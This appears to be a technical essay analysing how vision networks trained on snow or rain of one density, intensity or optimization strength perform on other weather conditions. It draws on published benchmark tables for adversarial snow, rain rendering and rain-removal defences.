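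Rain removal gives some evidence that the false edges mislead classifiers. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, ordinary rain lowered the accuracy of Inception v3 from 95.9% to 54.5%. Removing the streaks with software before classification raised it to between 82.4% and 85.8%, recovering 67 to 76% of the lost accuracy. The software works only from the rainy picture, without the label, so most of the information needed for classification must still have been there. Most of the errors were therefore probably caused by the streaks themselves, more than by what they covered. The streaks were thin and covered a small part of the picture, so the same may not hold for a downpour or for large flakes.

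## Whether training on one amount of snow or rain protects against another

A classifier trained on photographs with 300 snowflakes each may later have to classify photographs with 3,000 flakes, 300 much brighter flakes, or 300 flakes that an attacker has optimized against it. It could handle one of these changes and fail on another, so density, intensity and optimization need separate tests. Most published experiments change at least two of them together, often through a single setting such as "severity", "size" or "rain rate".

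### A grid of training and test densities

The most direct way to study density would be to train several copies of the same network, each with a different number of flakes, such as 0, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, and then test every copy at every density. Everything else, including the flakes' shapes, their brightness range and the length of training, would stay the same.

Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of the network trained with i flakes on images with j flakes. The share of the protection that carries over from i to j is then

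T(i → j) = [A(i, j) − A(0, j)] / [A(j, j) − A(0, j)].

For example, suppose three networks are tested on images with 3,000 flakes. The one trained without snow gets 10% right, the one trained on 300 flakes gets 40%, and the one trained on 3,000 flakes gets 60%. Training on 300 flakes then adds 30 percentage points and training on 3,000 adds 50, so T is 30/50, or 60%. A negative T would mean that training on light snow makes the network less accurate in heavy snow than training without snow.

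A published grid of training densities against test densities is hard to find for either snow or rain. The closest experiments cover only one row of such a grid, vary something other than density, or change the density only at test time.

With optimized snow, there is a theoretical reason to expect protection to carry over from heavy snow to light snow. An attacker who may use up to 3,000 flakes can switch off 2,900 of them. If each flake has its own brightness limit, every picture that the attacker can make with 100 flakes is also available with 3,000, so

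max over P₁₀₀ of L ≤ max over P₃₀₀₀ of L,

where P₁₀₀ and P₃₀₀₀ are the two sets of permitted snow. A network with a low worst-case loss for 3,000 flakes therefore has a low worst-case loss for 100 as well. Nothing guarantees the reverse.

In practice, the guarantee holds only for the images that the network trained on, and only if the training attack finds the true maximum. Kaufmann and colleagues' snow attack, for instance, tries only one arrangement of flakes. Experimenters can also use the inequality to check an attack's optimizer. If a network does better against an optimized attack with more flakes, the optimizer has failed somewhere.

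The argument doesn't apply to random snow. A network trained only on images with exactly 3,000 random flakes gets no training on light snow and might do badly on it. Drawing a different number of flakes for each training image would easily fix this.

### Keeping brightness fixed while adding flakes

All the flakes in the 2023 snow attack share one limit, ε, so n equally bright flakes can each have a brightness of at most ε/√n. With ε = 15, that maximum is 0.5 for 900 flakes and 0.25 for 3,600. Comparing these two attacks would mix the effects of density and intensity, so an experimenter who adds flakes to test density also needs to raise ε.

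One solution is to raise ε in proportion to √n, but a separate cap on every flake is cleaner. If ε were raised to 30 for 3,600 flakes, the attacker could set 900 flakes to 1 and the rest to 0, which would make individual flakes brighter than the experimenter intended.

The share of the picture that the snow covers also grows more slowly than the number of flakes, because flakes overlap. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 900 randomly placed flakes of 25 pixels each cover about 36% of the picture, and 3,600 cover about 83%. The experiment should therefore report coverage along with the count. If the program adds the flakes' light together, overlaps are brighter than single flakes, so very dense snow contains brighter spots even with a cap on each flake. Opacity blending would avoid the extra brightness, but not the overlap.

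### Networks can change places as snow gets denser

Schmalfuss and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the top row of the grid, but for optical flow. They varied the number of random white flakes, kept the flakes' other settings fixed, and measured how much the snow changed the motion estimates of networks whose standard training data contained no such particles.

| Flakes | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT |
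|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.94 | 5.28 | 3.55 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 7.58 | 7.94 | 5.33 | 2.97 |
| 3,000 | 11.95 | 10.29 | 6.75 | 5.03 |
| 4,000 | 17.01 | 12.35 | 7.75 | 7.40 |
| 5,000 | 23.42 | 14.62 | 8.67 | 9.81 |

The figures are in pixels, and lower is better. With 1,000 flakes, RAFT's estimates move less than half as far as SpyNet's, but with 5,000 they move further. FlowNet2 does better than FlowNetCRobust with 1,000 flakes but much worse with 5,000. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 flakes multiplies the movement by about seven for RAFT and by 2.4 for SpyNet.

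A developer who compared RAFT and SpyNet in light snow would therefore pick the wrong one for the heaviest snow. This is a good reason to test at several densities, although the result doesn't show what training would change, and classifiers may respond to density differently.

Changing the particles' intensity and shape can affect networks just as unevenly. When Schmalfuss and colleagues kept 3,000 particles but smeared each one into a short, fainter streak, the disturbance rose from 11.95 to 15.60 pixels for FlowNet2 and fell from 5.03 to 4.04 for RAFT. A test with snow may therefore be a poor guide to a network's performance in rain, even when the number of particles stays the same.

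### ResNet-50s trained on optimized snow

The best evidence on training with optimized snow comes from the early versions of Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark. Kang, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against snow attacks of different sizes and published the best accuracy at each test size, the ATA value:

| Test size ε | Best accuracy under snow | Points below an ordinary network on clean images |
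|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 84.0% | 2.7 |
| 0.125 | 81.1% | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 77.7% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 65.6% | 21.1 |
| 4 | 59.5% | 27.2 |
| 8 | 41.2% | 45.5 |

The last column compares these results with an ordinary ResNet-50's 86.7% accuracy on clean images from the same 100 classes. Training on snow nearly eliminates the damage from the weakest attack. At the strongest setting, even the best network classifies fewer than half of the images correctly, although it was trained against this same attack.

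The table probably reflects differences in intensity more than density, since ε presumably scales the finished snow here. But the two are hard to separate completely, because Kang and colleagues draw the flakes' intensities from an exponential distribution, which produces many faint flakes and a few bright ones. If a flake is visible only when its brightness exceeds 0.1, about 14% of the flakes are visible at an average brightness of 0.05, and about 37% at an average of 0.1. Doubling the intensity would then more than double the number of visible flakes, even though the program draws the same number.

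The six accuracies also don't measure transfer. A grid in an appendix to the paper has a row for every adversarially trained network and a column for every attack and size. Each ATA value is the best result in one column among networks trained on that attack, so 84.0% and 41.2% may come from different networks.

The summary scores give a rough lower bound on how well training on strong snow protects against weaker snow. In the 2020 version, Kang and colleagues compare one network per attack, each trained at the largest size, and the best UAR against each attack is above 80. For snow, the best network was presumably the one trained on snow up to size 8. A UAR of 80 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 54.5% over the six sizes. Since that network can't have exceeded 41.2% at size 8, it must have averaged at least 57% over the five smaller sizes.

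For comparison, the best networks for each of those five sizes average 73.6%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 averages about 8% over all six. So training on strong snow protects against weaker snow, but a network trained for the weaker snow may do noticeably better.

### Why train on stronger attacks than the test uses?

For each training batch, Kang and colleagues draw a distortion size at random between zero and the maximum instead of using one fixed size. They report that this improves performance against smaller distortions. When calculating ATA values, they also let the maximum training size differ from the test size, because this sometimes raises accuracy.

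The random draw of attack sizes may explain this. If the maximum is 4, every training attack is weaker than a test attack of size 4, and the average one is half as strong. Raising the maximum to 8 makes half of the training attacks stronger than the test attack, so the network trains on sizes both above and below 4.

Raising the maximum also leaves less training time for mild snow. With a maximum of 8, only about 3% of the training attacks are below 0.25, and fewer than 1% are below 0.0625. A developer who cares equally about all six sizes could sample training sizes on a logarithmic scale instead, so that sizes between 4 and 8 appear as often as sizes between 0.125 and 0.25.

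The training attack is also weaker than the test attack because it takes 10 optimization steps instead of 200. Kang and colleagues set the length of each snow step to √(0.001/steps), so 10 steps can cover a total distance of at most 0.1, and 200 steps can cover 0.45 if the test follows the same rule. A snow-trained network could therefore face better-optimized snow in testing than it saw in training, even at the same ε. The number of test steps probably isn't decisive, though, because repeating the tests with 50 steps instead of 200 changed the results only slightly.

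The same experiments with L∞ pixel noise give a clearer picture of how the training size matters. The right-hand column converts the published UAR scores back into average accuracy over test sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (out of 255):

| Largest noise in training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 86.2% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 85.5% | 36.2% |
| 4 | 83.9% | 43.6% |
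| 8 | 79.8% | 49.9% |
| 16 | 74.5% | 53.9% |
| 32 | 70.8% | 53.3% |

Training on very faint noise lowers clean accuracy by half a point and seems to help a great deal. But a network could reach the average of 28.1% without any protection against stronger noise. One with the best known accuracy at sizes 1 and 2, and almost none at the other four, would average 27.8%.

Training at the largest size has the different drawback of lowering accuracy under weak noise. The network trained this way classifies 70.8% of clean images correctly, and it presumably does no better when an attacker adds noise of size 1. The best network for that size reaches 84.6%, about 14 points higher. The overall average is also slightly lower than with a training maximum of 16.

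For nested attacks, a network's loss under weak attacks is guaranteed to be no higher than its loss under strong ones. But a network trained for strong attacks can satisfy this and still do worse on both weakly attacked and clean images than one trained for weak attacks. I expect a similar trade-off with snow, but noise changes every pixel and could affect clean accuracy differently.

### Training on light snow and testing on heavy snow

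An experiment with random snow is closer to the problem of an ordinary developer, who must prepare a classifier for a blizzard using photographs of light snow. CURE-TSR is a dataset of traffic-sign images in which snow, rain and other conditions are graded by severity from 0 (none) to 5. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained networks on levels 0 and 1 only, then tested them on levels 2 to 5.

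Some of the networks also received extra images from a generator, G(x, δ), which Robey had trained to turn sign images without snow into images with light snow. The vector δ sets what the added snow looks like. Robey tried three ways of choosing it:

- **Random:** draw several settings and train on all the resulting images.
- **Worst of several:** draw several settings at random and keep the one with the highest loss.
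- **Gradient search:** start from one setting and change it step by step to raise the loss.

The loss from the original image counted as much as the loss from the generated one. For snow, the accuracies in percent, over five training runs, were:

| Test level | Ordinary training | Noise training | 5 random settings | Worst of 10 | 10 gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
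| 3 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 56.1 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 58.3 |

Ordinary training included real level 1 images, and the resulting network performs well at level 2 but has lost 35 points by level 5. Generated snow adds only about two points at level 2 but nearly 16 at level 5, so it helps most where the test images differ most from the training images.

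It's surprising that a generator trained on light snow helps so much in heavy snow. This may be because the network sees the same sign under many different patterns of snow. The generator may also produce heavier snow than it was trained to imitate, especially if it adds snow to level 1 images that already have some. Measuring the amount of snow in the generated images would help decide between these explanations.

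Searching for harmful snow during training doesn't seem to have helped. Training with a single random setting scored 68.4% at level 5. Keeping the worst of ten settings did about as well, and gradient search did ten points worse. Robey suggests that gradient search stays too close to its starting point, whereas random sampling covers the whole range of settings. With pixel noise, by contrast, adversarial training is usually the stronger defence. But the test snow was random, so the experiment doesn't show which network would do best against an attacker.

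Rain was a much easier test. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 85.7% at level 2 to 80.4% at level 5. The best alternative was training on the worst of ten settings, which reached 81.6% at level 5. Training on examples found by gradient search reduced accuracy to 72.0% at level 2 and 63.3% at level 5. Using the hardest examples a search can find may therefore lower accuracy substantially, even in fairly mild weather.

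The experiment fills one row of a severity grid and includes no network trained directly on level 5. Robey expects that such a network would do better, which seems right, but calculating T requires its accuracy. The levels also don't vary density alone. Some signs at level 5 may be so hard to see that even a network trained on heavy snow would miss them, in which case 68.5% could be close to the highest achievable accuracy.

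*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) describes training in stages, at 25, then 50, then 100 millimetres of rain per hour. Training from scratch on heavy rain or on random rates failed to converge. Training on light rain first apparently enabled the network to learn from heavy rain, which is useful but different from protecting it against heavy rain it has never seen.

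A rain rate isn't a density either. In the Marshall–Palmer formula, a textbook description of raindrop sizes, the number of drops per cubic metre and their average diameter both grow with the rain rate to the power 0.21, so going from 25 to 100 millimetres per hour increases each by only about a third. A photograph of the heavier rain has somewhat more streaks and wider ones, so an experiment based on rain rates can't separate the effect of the number of streaks from the effect of their width.

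### From random weather to optimized weather

Training on random snow takes much less computation than training on optimized snow, because the trainer doesn't have to attack the network for every batch. Schmalfuss and colleagues trained optical flow networks with random snow added to none, half or all of the frames. (This share is separate from the number of flakes in a frame.) They report that training on random weather made a network more robust to weather and better at generalizing, with almost no additional computation.

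The training also helped RAFT in rain, but rain differs little from snow in this experiment, because the default rain consists of the same 3,000 white particles with longer motion blur. The result is good evidence that training on flakes can help with streaks of the same number and colour, but weaker evidence about rain from another renderer or rain that an attacker has optimized.

A defence can look better than it is because of how the tester generates the weather. *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* criticizes tests that use random weather, and also tests that use optimized weather from the same generator the defence was trained with. The second kind favours the defence even though the weather is optimized. For instance, if a generator always gives its flakes the same soft outline, a network can learn to ignore that outline and still fail on sharper flakes.

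The workshop paper avoids this bias by testing every defence with separate physics simulators, on two datasets of street scenes. The ATA values for snow are open to it because the same program draws the snow in training and in testing, so the 41.2% at size 8 may overestimate how well the network would handle equally strong snow from another program. Robey's test avoids this bias because its test images come from the dataset, not from the trained generator. But its snow is random, so the first criticism still applies.

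Training on optimized weather doesn't automatically protect against random weather either. Kang and colleagues examined this kind of transfer in 2019 by running their adversarially trained networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. Training on L2 noise made a ResNet-50 worse on ImageNet-C in the 2023 benchmark, which is some reason for caution. Optimization can also make flakes fainter, as in Kang and colleagues' example images. If this happens often, a network trained only on optimized snow may get few examples of heavy snowfall and perform poorly on images of an ordinary blizzard. Mixing random and optimized snow in each batch would be a sensible precaution.

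*Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* reports that adversarial training on images with artificial raindrops significantly improved robustness to real ones. The paper generates these images with a variant of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

The generated images closely resemble real ones, both to people and in statistical comparisons, so the networks didn't have to generalize very far. Real drops on a pane of glass also vary in number, size and position all at once. Improved performance on real images is therefore useful, but it doesn't show whether training on a few drops protects against many.

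### Removing the rain first

A developer can put a rain-removal network g in front of the classifier instead of retraining it, so that the classifier receives g(x′) rather than the rainy image x′. Training g requires pairs of rainy and clean images, from which it learns to turn the rainy image into the clean one. A good remover could help many classifiers without changing their weights.

Zhai and colleagues train the remover on optimized rain. They mix several rain layers into one, which gives more varied rain than any single attack would. Adding three layers of 100 streaks each gives up to 300 streaks at full brightness, while averaging them gives up to 300 streaks at a third of the brightness. Either way, the remover trains on denser rain than a single attack produces.

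Inception v3's accuracy on rainy images changed as follows:

| Treatment of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rain removal | 54.5% |
| Remover without optimized rain in training | 82.4% |
| Remover with mixed optimized rain in training | 85.6% |

A remover that was not trained on optimized rain raises accuracy by 27.9 points, and training it on optimized rain adds another 3.2. Accuracy without rain is 95.9%, so the extra training closes about a quarter of the remaining gap. If the test used 1,000 images, as the main attack experiments did, 3.2 points is about twice the standard error of the difference between two independent samples. Both removers processed the same images, so the comparison is probably more reliable than this estimate implies.

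The test rain seems to be the denser of the two kinds of ordinary rain from the attack experiments, because that rain fooled Inception v3 on 45.5% of images, which leaves exactly 54.5%. The small gain is more interesting because a separate renderer drew this rain, so the remover can't have benefited from learning the quirks of the attack's own generator. Training on optimized rain does seem to help with random rain here, though perhaps only because it adds variety. Mixing random layers from the attack's generator into the training data instead would test this.

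The test covers one amount of rain, so it doesn't show whether the remover works as well in lighter or heavier rain. It would be easy to train the remover once and test it on photographs with different numbers of streaks. The test should include photographs without rain, because a remover may mistake thin bright objects such as wires or railings for streaks and erase them.

A white-box attacker could also optimize the rain against the remover and the classifier together:

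max over p in P of L(f(g(A(x, p))), y).

If the remover g is an ordinary neural network, the attacker can compute gradients through it as well as through the classifier. The attacker could then look for streaks that g leaves in place, or that cause g to damage the object while removing them. Neither good accuracy in ordinary rain nor training on rain optimized against the classifier alone is strong evidence that the system would withstand this attack.

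Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* that small adversarial changes to an image can disrupt rain removers. They also found that removers are more vulnerable when the image is already badly degraded, partly because the changes are then harder to notice. A remover that performs well in light rain may therefore be easier to attack in heavy rain, when removing the rain matters most for classification.
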